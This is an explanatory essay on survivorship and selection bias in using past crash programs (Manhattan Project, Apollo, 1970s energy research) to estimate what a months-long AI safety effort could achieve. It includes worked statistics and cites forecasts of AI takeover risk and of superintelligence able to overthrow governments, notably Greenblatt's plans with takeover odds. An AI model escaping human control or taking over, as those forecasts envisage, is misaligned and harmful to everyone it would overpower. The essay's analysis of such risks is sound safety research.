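# Case selection and survivorship bias in estimates drawn from crash programs

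## Crash programs and the question they are used to answer

A crash program is an effort in which a government or company commits exceptional money, people and authority to reaching a defined technical goal by a deadline. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Apollo Moon landings and the COVID-19 vaccines are also often cited. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence reliable and under human control, think AI developers may at some point have only a few months to make very powerful systems safe. They have turned to crash programs to estimate how much an urgent, well-funded effort could get done in that time. Direct experience is scarce, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields.

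### Reasoning from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the outcome of a new one. A base rate is the share of that class that had a given outcome. Suppose a couple planning a kitchen renovation ask twenty neighbors how theirs went. Those twenty renovations are the reference class, and if six finished by the promised date, the base rate of finishing on time is 30 percent. The couple would do well to start from that figure, whatever their builder tells them. Forecasters call this the outside view, which means estimating from how similar cases turned out before looking at the details of the plan.

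People disagree about which cases are similar. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave an example in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She said that forecasters of AI's effect on the economy fall into two camps, each relying on an outside view. One camp looks at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew at about 2 percent a year even as electricity, television and the computer arrived, and concludes that AI will leave growth about where it was. The other looks at the last 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC to today's rate, and concludes that it could rise steeply again. The first camp distrusts figures for ancient economies, though both accept that the Industrial Revolution sped up growth. Their forecasts range from an extra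 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000 percent a year or more. Cotra sides with the second camp and admits that her account may not be perfectly balanced, but the forecasts clearly depend a lot on the choice of reference class.

### Survivorship bias

A reference class can also mislead when the cases that failed are missing from the set studied, an error called survivorship bias. The Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of an investor who averages the returns of today's mutual funds, which leaves out the funds that did badly and closed.

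The best-known illustration comes from Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. Wald wanted to know how dangerous enemy hits were to a plane, but he had damage records only for the planes that came back. Casselman works through one of Wald's examples in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*. Of 400 planes sent out, 380 returned: 320 with no hits, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. An inspector who saw only the returning planes would count 102 hits on 60 planes and no losses, which would suggest that a hit never brings a plane down.

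Wald got round this by imagining that the enemy had fired dummy bullets. All 400 planes would then have come home, 80 of them with at least one hit. Now let q be the chance that a plane survives any single hit, and assume for simplicity that q stays the same from one hit to the next. Only a fraction q of the planes due to take one hit actually return, only q² of those due to take two, and so on. Dividing each count of survivors by the right power of q recovers the number of planes there would have been, and these numbers must add up to 80:

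32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15 percent chance of destroying the plane. About 12 of the 20 lost planes were therefore destroyed by their first hit and about 5 by their second. These estimates depend on Wald's stated assumption that enemy fire caused every loss. They also depend on knowing that 400 planes set out and 20 did not return, which nobody could have learned by inspecting the survivors. A list of famous crash programs does not include the equivalent figures, which are how many programs were started and how many failed.

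In the usual story, the military meant to reinforce the parts of the plane where returning bombers had the most holes, and Wald told them to armor the engines instead, because planes with holes there had not come back. Casselman found little support for the dramatic parts of this story. Eight of Wald's memoranda on the subject survive, but only one deals with the vulnerability of different sections of a plane, and none contains advice to the military on what to do. In a postscript, however, Casselman concedes that his indignation went too far. W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group's research, confirmed in a 1980 note that the military did lean toward protecting the most-hit parts, and that Wald, assuming hits fell evenly over the planes, saw why the returning planes were misleading. The famous drawing of a plane covered in red dots is a modern reconstruction, and nobody knows whether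 Wald drew anything like it. Plus' *Selection and survivorship bias* credits the drawing to Martin Grandjean and a contributor called McGeddon, and credits the US Air Force only with the concept of the hit plot.

### Why the estimate is for months

AI strategists use the term "crunch time" for the few months in which AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. In Cotra's account, it begins when society learns that AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading AI laboratory, perhaps at all of them. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She speaks of having 6, 12 or 18 months before radical superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

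Cotra would use that interval to move as much AI labor as possible from improving AI to protective work. Part of that work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems honest and willing to do what people ask. The rest includes finding and patching security holes in power grids and weapons systems, preparing defenses against engineered diseases, and building tools that help people negotiate and make good decisions together. She reads the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as versions of the same idea. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* similarly concludes that the companies have in effect admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI as well once AI improves itself.

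The plan needs a window that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months or a year even if nobody deliberately slows down. If an AI system went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, there would be no time to respond. The plan could also fail if the first automated researchers were brilliant at improving AI but poor at everything else, because there would be little useful work to give them during those months. Even a year is only the minimum for the plan to make sense. Cotra thinks 12 months "is just not enough time" and would much prefer to spread the transition over 10 or 20 years.

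She guesses that the plan would most likely fail because companies under pressure from competitors would never make the switch, so that out of AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people, perhaps 100 would be working on safety. She also thinks alignment could prove intractable, but considers that a less likely cause of failure. If companies never make the switch, the crash program never starts, and the history of programs that did start can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

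How many months there are depends largely on lead time: how far a leading AI developer is ahead of the next, and so how long it can slow down before a rival overtakes it. A developer can spend a given month of lead only once. As *Slowing AI*, a short post on crunch time, points out, a laboratory that burns its lead now cannot burn it later, when more capable AI models could help with safety research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has sorted the possibilities by how much political will they require. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives these lengths:

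| Plan | What it relies on | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead for focused safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that offers minimal support, with limited computing power | Almost none |

A fifth plan, E, covers the case in which there is almost no dedicated effort and the main task is to create some political will. Greenblatt puts the risk that AI takes over at 7 percent under plan A and 75 percent under plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgments, with no track record to support them. He also concludes that most effort should go into plans C and D, so the situations he considers most worth preparing for are the ones with the least time. *Ten people on the inside* describes something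 close to plan D, a company that says it cares about AI risk but does little about it, while about ten of its employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously.

By late 2026 the question had become more pressing. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of working at that level, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that developers should probably slow down now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less sure of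 the danger and unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. If a slowdown became necessary, they would want governments to set thresholds for automated AI research and give companies that pass one an incentive to shift resources from the riskiest research toward making further automation safer. Whether any of these measures is worthwhile depends in part on what safety researchers could do with the extra months.

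### The Manhattan Project as a model

People were already making the comparison with wartime physics when AI systems were far weaker. In May 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* argued that the ordinary channels of government were too slow for what was coming: "Hence the need for a new Manhattan Project." The author concedes that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a political cliché that seldom deserves the excitement, but makes an exception for AI. The project would compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety research and would train the riskiest models in government data centers cut off from outside networks. As part of the argument, the author compares the cost of the atomic bomb, $24 billion in today's dollars, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

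The same month, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" for the technical problem of building safe AI, a scientific effort "even more ambitious than the Manhattan Project". It might be a single isolated facility, a network of university laboratories or a set of large cash prizes. The article also cites the International Space Station, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the physics laboratory CERN and the US defense research agency DARPA as inspiration. All of these are celebrated, and the list includes no canceled or failed programs.

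Other writers have made the same request with less discussion of the history. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asks the US government to fund "a crash project of research" on reducing the threats from AI and algorithms. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, calls for a Manhattan Project to keep AI systems under human control. Others use the analogy to argue for advancing AI capability rather than safety. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to acquire advanced AI.

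Most of this is about how to organize an effort and how seriously to take it, and the comparison may be sound on those points. None of these proposals works out a base rate, but a reader can easily come away with the forecast that enough talent and money will solve a hard technical problem quickly. Even the Manhattan Project, the favorite example, gives that forecast weak support when only months are available. Salon dates the first nuclear chain reaction to 1942, shortly after the project began, and the first bomb test to July 1945. That is at least two and a half years, while Greenblatt's plan C allows nine months at most.

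### Cases, dates and weights

Anyone who uses past crash programs to make an estimate for a months-long safety effort has to decide which cases to count, how to date them and how much weight to give each. The choice of cases raises Wald's problem of survivorship bias. If the list includes only successes, the estimated base rate of success will be 100 percent, whatever share of programs actually succeeded.

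Dates matter because the question is about speed. A program's window is the period, with a stated start and end, in which it had to produce its result. Its head start is the knowledge, people and equipment that existed before the window began. A program that delivers one year after its official launch but draws on ten years of earlier laboratory work is a one-year success if counted from the launch and an eleven-year success if counted from the start of the laboratory work. Either date may be reasonable, depending on whether AI safety researchers would enter crunch time with a comparable head start.

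Forecasters weight past programs by relevance because none closely resembles the new one. Suppose a forecaster has four cases, two successes and two failures. With equal weights, the estimate is 50 percent. If the forecaster counts one success as three times as relevant as each of the other cases, the estimate rises to 67 percent, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about any of them. Forecasters therefore need to give reasons for their weights, and for AI safety those reasons are hard to settle. Every program on the usual lists relied on human labor, whereas crunch-time research would rely heavily on AI. Cotra expects AI to help most where researchers can quickly tell whether something worked, as with code, and less with running a year-long plan that involves thousands of people. She adds that stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment takes a long time in any case. On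 that view, a past program whose staff could test their work within days is better evidence about a few months of alignment research than one that had to wait for factories.

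## How leaving out failures changes the estimate

Nobody has a count of crash programs comparable to Wald's count of planes. A forecaster can still work out how misleading a list of famous programs is likely to be by asking how much more likely a success is to be included than a failure.

### The listing formula

The listing probability is the chance that a program with a given outcome ends up on the list people cite. Suppose governments and companies have run 40 crash programs, of which 10 succeeded and 30 failed, so the true success rate is 25 percent. Because writers remember successes better, the listing probability is 80 percent for a success and 5 percent for a failure. On average, the list will contain 8 successes and 1.5 failures. Successes will then make up about 84 percent of the entries, and a reader who takes the list as the reference class will wrongly conclude that crash programs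 usually work.

The general result is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. Let S be the number of successes and F the number of failures, and let a and b be their listing probabilities. The list will contain aS successes and bF failures on average, so

apparent odds = aS / bF = true odds × (a / b)

The fraction a/b is the listing ratio, which here is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The true odds of success are 10/30, or one success for every three failures. Multiplying them by 16 gives apparent odds of 5.33, which again correspond to a success rate of 84 percent.

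The shares of successes and failures that writers list affect the estimated success rate only through their ratio. A list with 8 percent of successes and 0.5 percent of failures is as misleading as one with 80 percent and 5 percent, though it is a tenth as long. A longer list is therefore no better unless its compilers made a special effort to find failures.

The true odds of success are the apparent odds divided by the listing ratio. Odds of x mean a success rate of x / (x + 1). The table gives the true success rate for three lists.

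| Listing ratio | List shows 50% success | List shows 84% success | List shows 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 95% |
| 2 | 33% | 73% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 57% | 83% |
| 8 | 11% | 40% | 70% |
| 16 | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| 32 | 3% | 14% | 37% |

A forecaster who has the middle list and thinks the ratio is between 8 and 32 should give a range of 14 to 40 percent. Studying the listed programs more closely will not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about the missing programs.

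The formula does not work when a list contains no failures, like the one in Salon's proposal for an AI safety project. The apparent odds are then infinite, and dividing them by any number leaves them infinite. Such a list can easily arise by chance. If each of the 30 failures independently has a 5 percent chance of being listed, all 30 will be missing about 21 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 30). The list still allows a rough lower limit on the true success rate. Eight listed successes, at an 80 percent listing probability, suggest about 10 successes in all. If there were 58 failures, each with the same 5 percent chance of being listed, the chance that none made the list would be just over 5 percent, the threshold below which researchers conventionally reject a hypothesis. A list of eight successes and no failures is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as 10 in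 68, or about 15 percent.

Statisticians make much the same correction when they have deliberately chosen a sample by outcome. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) deals with events such as wars, where non-events can outnumber events by thousands to one. A random sample would contain hardly any wars, so it is more efficient to collect many wars, add a random fraction of the non-events, and adjust the results. The course notes *Rare Events* give code for one such adjustment, which weights each outcome by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, a listed success would get a weight of 0.25 / 0.842, about 0.30, and a listed failure 0.75 / 0.158, about 4.75. Each failure would then count 16 times as much as each success, which equals the listing ratio.

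This method needs the true share of events as an input. According to the documentation for Zelig, a statistics package that offers the correction, the user supplies that share or a lower and upper bound on it. With crash programs, the true share is what the forecaster is trying to find out. The method also relies on a random draw of non-events, but failures usually get onto popular lists because somebody found them memorable.

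### Mistaken lessons about method

Leaving out failures also distorts conclusions about why some programs succeeded. Suppose 20 of the 40 programs were bold and relied entirely on one untried design, while the other 20 were cautious, and each result is scored from 0 to 10. Ten of the bold programs fully reach their goal and score 10, and the other ten collapse and score 0. Every cautious program delivers half of what it promised and scores 5. Both groups average 5, so boldness makes no difference to average performance.

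If only a full 10 counts as success, there are again 10 successes and 30 failures. With the same listing probabilities, the list will contain on average 8 bold successes, half a bold failure and one cautious failure. Bold programs will seem to succeed 94 percent of the time (8 out of 8.5), when the true figure is 50 percent. Only bold programs reach the goal in full, as the list correctly reflects, and a government with no use for half a result might reasonably choose boldness. But it would mistake an even chance for a near certainty, and it would know very little about the ten programs that collapsed.

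Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, found this pattern in how people learn about management. At any given time, people can observe only the companies that have survived, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. Among survivors, risky practices can appear to improve performance even if they have no relation to it in the full population of companies. Denrell concluded that practices which concentrate resources will also look better than practices which spread them. Crash programs concentrate resources by definition, so people who look only at survivors will tend to overrate crash programs.

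In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell came to the idea. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the presenter said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought failing spectacularly would take the same qualities, since a bad project costs the most when its leader won't give up and keeps persuading others to fund it. The leaders of celebrated crash programs tend to receive similar praise.

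Denrell gave two reasons why the error persists. First, companies whose strategy fails either close or change course, and in both cases information about the strategy becomes scarce. Second, people describe the same behavior differently once they know the outcome, calling a risky decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Even a complete list of programs would not fix this second problem. A forecaster who adds failed programs but relies on histories written after the collapse may find that all of them had reckless leaders, and wrongly conclude that good leadership explains why other programs succeeded.

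Surviving more rounds of selection does not always indicate more skill. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) built a simple model in which survivors' average skill rises at first but can eventually fall, even though skill in the model is unrelated to risk-taking.

Writers can add to the bias by also choosing among the successes. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary population in which 6 of 17 successes share some feature. A writer telling a story about that feature can easily pick five successes, four of which have it, even though people with the feature are more likely to fail than to succeed in the population as a whole. Similarly, a writer who already believes in centralized direction could assemble an equally convincing set of centralized crash programs.

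Lifchits and colleagues then tested whether such examples change what people believe. They recruited participants online and had them bet on which of two unnamed founders, a college graduate or a dropout, had started a company that became worth a billion dollars. A correct bet earned a dollar. Before betting, one group saw five successful companies with a co-founder who had graduated, another saw the same five companies with a co-founder who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. The main analysis covered 1,317 people, and everyone in it who had seen examples had confirmed that the researchers picked them to fit one side.

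Among participants who saw graduates, 87 percent bet on the graduate, compared with 47 percent of those who saw no examples and 32 percent of those who saw dropouts. Most people in all three groups were at least fairly confident in their bets, and many offered a causal explanation, although the researchers had given them none. The stakes were tiny, and the participants were not professional forecasters, who may be harder to sway. Still, the result suggests that telling readers the cases are hand-picked will do little to protect them. A forecaster who works through the listing formula at least has to quantify the problem.

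### Geddes and selection on the outcome

Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to explain revolutions and economic booms. Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they turned out and then drawing conclusions from them. Political scientists usually call this "selecting on the dependent variable", where the dependent variable is whatever the researcher wants to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) took three respected arguments based on such cases and tested them on wider sets of cases.

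Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept workers under tight control, and many scholars concluded that repressing labor helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where unions were illegal, wholly controlled or subject to severe violence, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since the test did not control for other influences on growth.

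The scholars who used the East Asian sample picked a region they knew well and did not set out to select fast-growing economies. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year in this period, against 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing by region was nearly the same as choosing by growth. Someone who takes all their crash programs from one country's most successful decade makes the same mistake, even if success is not a stated criterion.

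Geddes also tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution, which was based mainly on France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that pressure from foreign powers sets off a revolution where landowners are strong enough to block reform and villages are independent enough to rebel. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that seemed to meet those social conditions and examined what happened after they lost a war and were invaded or lost territory. Of eight such defeats, only one, in Bolivia, led to a revolution within 20 years. Two other revolutions came without a recent defeat.

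Geddes's third case was a study by the economist Albert Hirschman of inflation in Chile up to 1961. Inflation had fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that the country's competing groups might be learning restraint. Inflation then climbed again. A program can likewise look like a success if its history stops while it is going well.

### What a list of successes can support

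People who cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo may be arguing only that such an effort can succeed, without estimating how often it does. One success is enough to refute the claim that no government could ever organize such an effort, but it sets almost no limit on the odds. If only 1 in 100 programs succeeded, 100 attempts would still produce at least one success about 63 percent of the time. One success also shows only that the program's own goal was achievable with the people, money and head start it had. Apollo proved that astronauts could reach the Moon, but it leaves open whether anyone can align a superintelligent AI system, in a few months or at all.

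Scholars who study a small number of cases in depth make a larger claim for successes. The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba had written in a 1994 textbook that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about causes from cases that all share one outcome. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, thought this went much too far, and described three things such studies can do:

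- They can eliminate explanations. If one successful program had no single leader in charge, then a single leader is not necessary for success.
- They can turn up explanations that nobody had thought of, by showing in detail how a result came about. Other researchers can then test those explanations on a wider set of cases.
- They can support reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, for example if a program had lost its funding halfway. How convincing this is depends on how well the researcher understands the case.

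The two sides disagree less than the textbook's language suggests. King, Keohane and Verba concede later in the same book that studying one outcome can be a useful first step. Geddes, too, calls such studies ideal for working out how something came about, and objects only when a researcher treats them as a test of the theory they produced. Collier and Mahoney agree that studying a case more closely cannot cure selection bias. A detailed history of the Manhattan Project may explain well why that project worked, but it doesn't make the project more representative of crash programs.

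Collier and Mahoney also show that selecting only successes can make a cause look weaker than it is. In their invented data set, each extra unit of the cause goes with 0.77 extra units of the outcome. When they keep only the cases with high outcomes, the figure drops to 0.18. A case with little of the main cause can reach a high outcome only if something unusual has pushed it up, and a sample of high outcomes contains many such cases. By this reasoning, if money steadily improves a program's chances, a list of successes may make money look less important than it is, because the poorly funded programs on the list succeeded through luck.

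This is compatible with Denrell's result, which concerns practices that spread outcomes in both directions. Such practices look better among survivors than they are, but a cause that shifts all outcomes the same way can look weaker than it is. Collier and Mahoney warn that researchers who study extreme cases may also make the opposite error, overrating a special combination of circumstances as a general explanation.

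There is one condition under which successes alone can show that a method helps. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out one conditional probability from another,

P(success | method) / P(success) = P(method | success) / P(method)

The left side is how much more often programs using the method succeed than programs in general. The right side is how much more common the method is among successes than among all programs. In the example of bold and cautious programs, every success was bold but only half of all programs were, so bold programs succeed at twice the average rate, 50 percent against 25. The calculation doesn't require a list of failures, but it does require the share of all programs that were bold, and most of those programs failed. As Lifchits and colleagues point out, the successes must also be representative of all successes, which hand-picked ones seldom are. The forecaster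 also needs the base rate to turn "twice the average" into a probability. A list of successes can't provide the base rate or show how long a typical program takes, since slow programs may be missing too.

### Which failures to add

A forecaster who adds failures to a sample of successes has to decide which failures are comparable. Most of Collier and Mahoney's objections to Geddes are about this choice. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states with no colonial past, and had expressly excluded several of the Latin American revolutions that Geddes used. Collier and Mahoney also note that looking only at fast-growing countries should have weakened the correlation between labor repression and growth, but Geddes found it stronger there. They suspect that this result depends on which countries went into each comparison and how Geddes classified Chile, Argentina and Uruguay,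 and they judge it ambiguous. Hirschman had written that the opposite reading of Chile was possible, but Geddes cut that sentence when quoting him.

These are serious objections to the individual findings, but they don't refute the general argument. Collier and Mahoney themselves regard testing a theory on a wider set of cases as indispensable. They ask only that the same causes could plausibly be at work in the added cases. The relevant failures are therefore real crash programs that fell short, not underfunded laboratory projects that came to nothing.

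Collier and Mahoney suggest selecting cases by a suspected cause instead of by the outcome. A forecaster could do this by gathering every program that received exceptional funding and a deadline, whatever became of it. Collier and Mahoney acknowledge that this method can introduce bias if the outcome partly determines the supposed cause. Governments often give more money to programs that are already going well, so the forecaster should select programs by the funding promised at the start and ignore later increases.

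### When failures are the famous cases

The listing ratio can also favor failures. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that the literature on military deterrence covered almost nothing else. They said that a reader of one major study, by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, rarely came across anything but failures in hundreds of pages. A deterrence failure produces a crisis that historians can study, while a success may go unnoticed. Collier and Mahoney defend the study, saying George and Smoke mainly wanted to explain how failures differ from one another, but agree that such cases are a poor test of whether deterrence works.

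Something similar could happen with crash programs. A project that publicly wastes billions may stay notorious for decades, while one that quietly fixes a fault before it does any harm is soon forgotten. Suppose failures have a 40 percent chance of being listed and successes 10 percent, a listing ratio of one quarter. The 40 programs from the first example would then produce a list of 1 success and 12 failures, and the apparent success rate would be 8 percent instead of the true 25 percent.

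Forecasters therefore have to argue for a separate listing ratio for each list. The list's purpose matters a good deal, since someone who wants to inspire a new program will look for successes, while someone trying to stop one will look for failures. Secrecy matters too, because a government can hide a canceled program more easily than a weapon it has used. The problem remains when forecasters draw on academic research. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, observe that researchers usually study practices that have spread widely, because more data exist on them.

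A forecaster who has a complete record of a field can measure the ratio directly. If a register contains 50 successes and 200 failures, and popular accounts mention 20 of the successes and 4 of the failures, then the listing probabilities are 40 percent and 2 percent, and the ratio is 20. That figure applies to that field and that kind of account. Using it elsewhere requires some reason to think that successes are favored over failures to a similar degree there.

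A single listing rate for failures can also hide large differences among them. The 5 percent in the first example could be an average over 3 public collapses, each with a 40 percent chance of being listed, and 27 quiet cancellations, each with a 1 percent chance. The list would still contain about 1.5 failures, but quiet cancellations would make up fewer than one in five of those listed, despite being 90 percent of all failures. Someone who added one or two well-known collapses to balance the list would learn how programs fail in public, but very little about the much more common case in which a program runs out of money and ends quietly.

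## The programs that usually get listed

Forecasters can't correct a list for missing failures until they know how its compiler chose the entries. Most compilers give no selection rule, or give one that excludes all failures.

### Lists of fast and famous projects

Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, keeps a list of quick projects on a web page called "Fast". It has 24 entries, including the Eiffel Tower and the COVID-19 vaccines. His only stated rule is that entries are examples of "people quickly accomplishing ambitious things together", which excludes failures and slow successes. He asks readers to send more entries under the same rule.

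According to the entry on the Xerox Alto, an early personal computer, an engineer said he could build a futuristic computer in three months, and a Xerox executive bet him a case of wine that he couldn't. The page would not include an engineer who made the same bet and lost.

By Collison's dates, eleven of the projects took nine months or less, the most time that Greenblatt's plan C allows for AI safety work. Three of the eleven were first versions of software, and others built on years of earlier effort. NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon 134 days after deciding to do so, but Congress had been funding the Apollo program since 1961. Collison writes that Dee Hock launched the BankAmericard, which later became Visa, in 90 days "starting from scratch". But according to 99% Invisible, a design podcast, Bank of America had mailed more than a million BankAmericards across California in the card's first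 months, years before Hock's launch.

Slow projects appear on the page only for contrast. New York opened 28 subway stations in under five years at the start of the twentieth century, and Collison contrasts this with the Second Avenue line, where three stations took almost 17 years. He also mentions California's high-speed railway and a San Francisco bus lane that took about 7,600 days. He asks why so many of the fast construction projects date from before 1970. There may well have been a slowdown, but comparing some of the fastest old projects with some of the slowest recent ones will exaggerate it.

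Journalists reuse such lists. The Hustle's *Which ambitious projects were done the fastest?* drew on Collison's examples in November 2020, just after Moderna announced the results of its vaccine trial. The writer admitted that the cases were "not apples-to-apples" but found it encouraging that people could "get monumental things done very quickly". The writer counted the vaccine as a success while it still faced hurdles. Seeing the same projects in both places also gives a reader no additional evidence, because one list comes from the other.

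Time opens an article with the claim that nothing inspires the United States to technological daring like a national emergency. Its examples are synthetic rubber, aluminum, manned rockets and the Manhattan Project, all of them successes. Testing the claim would require knowing what else the government attempted in emergencies. World Science Festival's *The Long Shadow Of The Manhattan Project Part I* asks which later projects match the Manhattan Project's "scale and success", a criterion that excludes failures, and suggests Apollo and the decoding of the human genome.

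People also disagree about which programs succeeded. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) notes that the genome project arguably produced little of tangible use by itself, though it gave researchers new tools and methods. He thinks the US "War on Cancer" looks like a failure mainly because cancer still kills so many people, even though many cancers are now treatable and scientists learned a great deal. A program with a modest, checkable goal is more likely to be listed as a success than one that promised to end a disease, even if the second did more good.

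### The comparison that includes energy research

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) is unusual in including a disappointing case. It compares the two famous programs with the energy research that the US government funded after the oil crises of the 1970s. It gives no formal rule for choosing cases. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are included because people cite them as proof of what research spending can achieve. Energy research, the disappointing case, is included because Congress was debating it, not because anyone was looking for failures.

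| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Average per year | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

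Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The analysts date the Manhattan Project's peak year to 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944, when total government spending was far higher. NASA has published two totals for Apollo, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion in the dollars of the time, probably because people disagree about which missions and studies belong to the program.

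Even so, a shortage of money can't fully explain why energy research did worse. In the late 1970s it received as much per year as Apollo and more than the Manhattan Project, although it was a much smaller commitment relative to the economy. The analysts point to three other differences:

- The threat was largely economic. The Manhattan Project was a response to the fear of a German bomb, and Apollo to Soviet successes in space.
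- Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted. The government wanted a wider range of energy sources, technologies that could make money and less damage to the environment.
- The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, but private buyers had to want the new energy technologies.

These explanations are plausible, but the analysts worked them out after the results were known. NASA officially listed five goals for Apollo, including preeminence in space and a program of scientific exploration. The landing now looks like the single, clear goal partly because it is the one most people remember.

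If the analysts are right, AI safety resembles energy research in two ways. "Keep AI under human control" is much harder to turn into one testable target than "land on the Moon", and private companies build and sell the systems. Someone would therefore need to define a narrower goal before an AI safety program started.

President Nixon gave energy research the single goal and deadline of a crash program. According to *In the Spirit of Apollo, with the Determination of the Manhattan Project*, he announced Project Independence in November 1973 with the words of that title, and pledged that the country would be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. In 1979 the Iranian Revolution set off a second energy crisis. The program's goals later multiplied, but that was one of the ways it failed, so a forecaster who left it out for that reason would be excluding a failure from the sample.

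The Carter administration then turned to a different success, comparing its plan for synthetic fuels with the wartime synthetic rubber program, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Carter Energy Plan*. American Affairs, which considers the rubber program one of the most successful industrial policies in US history, reports that its 51 plants cost about a third as much as the Manhattan Project and that output rose from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million in 1945. Heritage, a conservative think tank that opposed the fuel plan, objected that the two programs differed in scope and size.

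Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, and the program ended in 1986. The Congressional Research Service attributes its end to lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative trouble and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Cheaper oil would have hurt even a well-run program, so the case isn't clear evidence that the technology failed. Still, this was the second time politicians had used a famous success to justify an energy program and been disappointed.

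A third attempt, the "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence", never started. A member of Congress introduced a bill for it in January 2009, with seven goals that included cheaper solar power, a working fusion reactor and a way to make radioactive waste harmless for 5,000 years. In June the House voted 256 to 172 against substituting it for another bill. Lists of crash programs almost never include those that were proposed but not started.

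### What the Manhattan Project's money bought

The Manhattan Project is the standard example almost everywhere except in Collison's list. In its official history, the US Department of Energy (2010) calls the project the "organizational model" for the large scientific programs that followed. The Army Corps of Engineers managed it under General Leslie Groves and brought together university scientists, industrial contractors and the government. At its peak in June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans, and most of these workers didn't know what they were helping to build.

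The people in charge badly underestimated the cost. When Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime research, asked President Roosevelt to approve the expanded project in December 1942, he guessed it would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, five times as much. The Congressional Research Service cites an even lower first estimate, $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project cost about fifteen times that and ran past 1944.

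Wellerstein explains that secrecy hid the overrun. The early money came from Roosevelt's discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without learning much about what they were paying for. An open program that cost five times its estimate might well have lost its funding. Anyone who expects an AI safety program to do as well has to ask whether it would be similarly protected from scrutiny, and Wellerstein doubts that a democracy should want to offer that protection.

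Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

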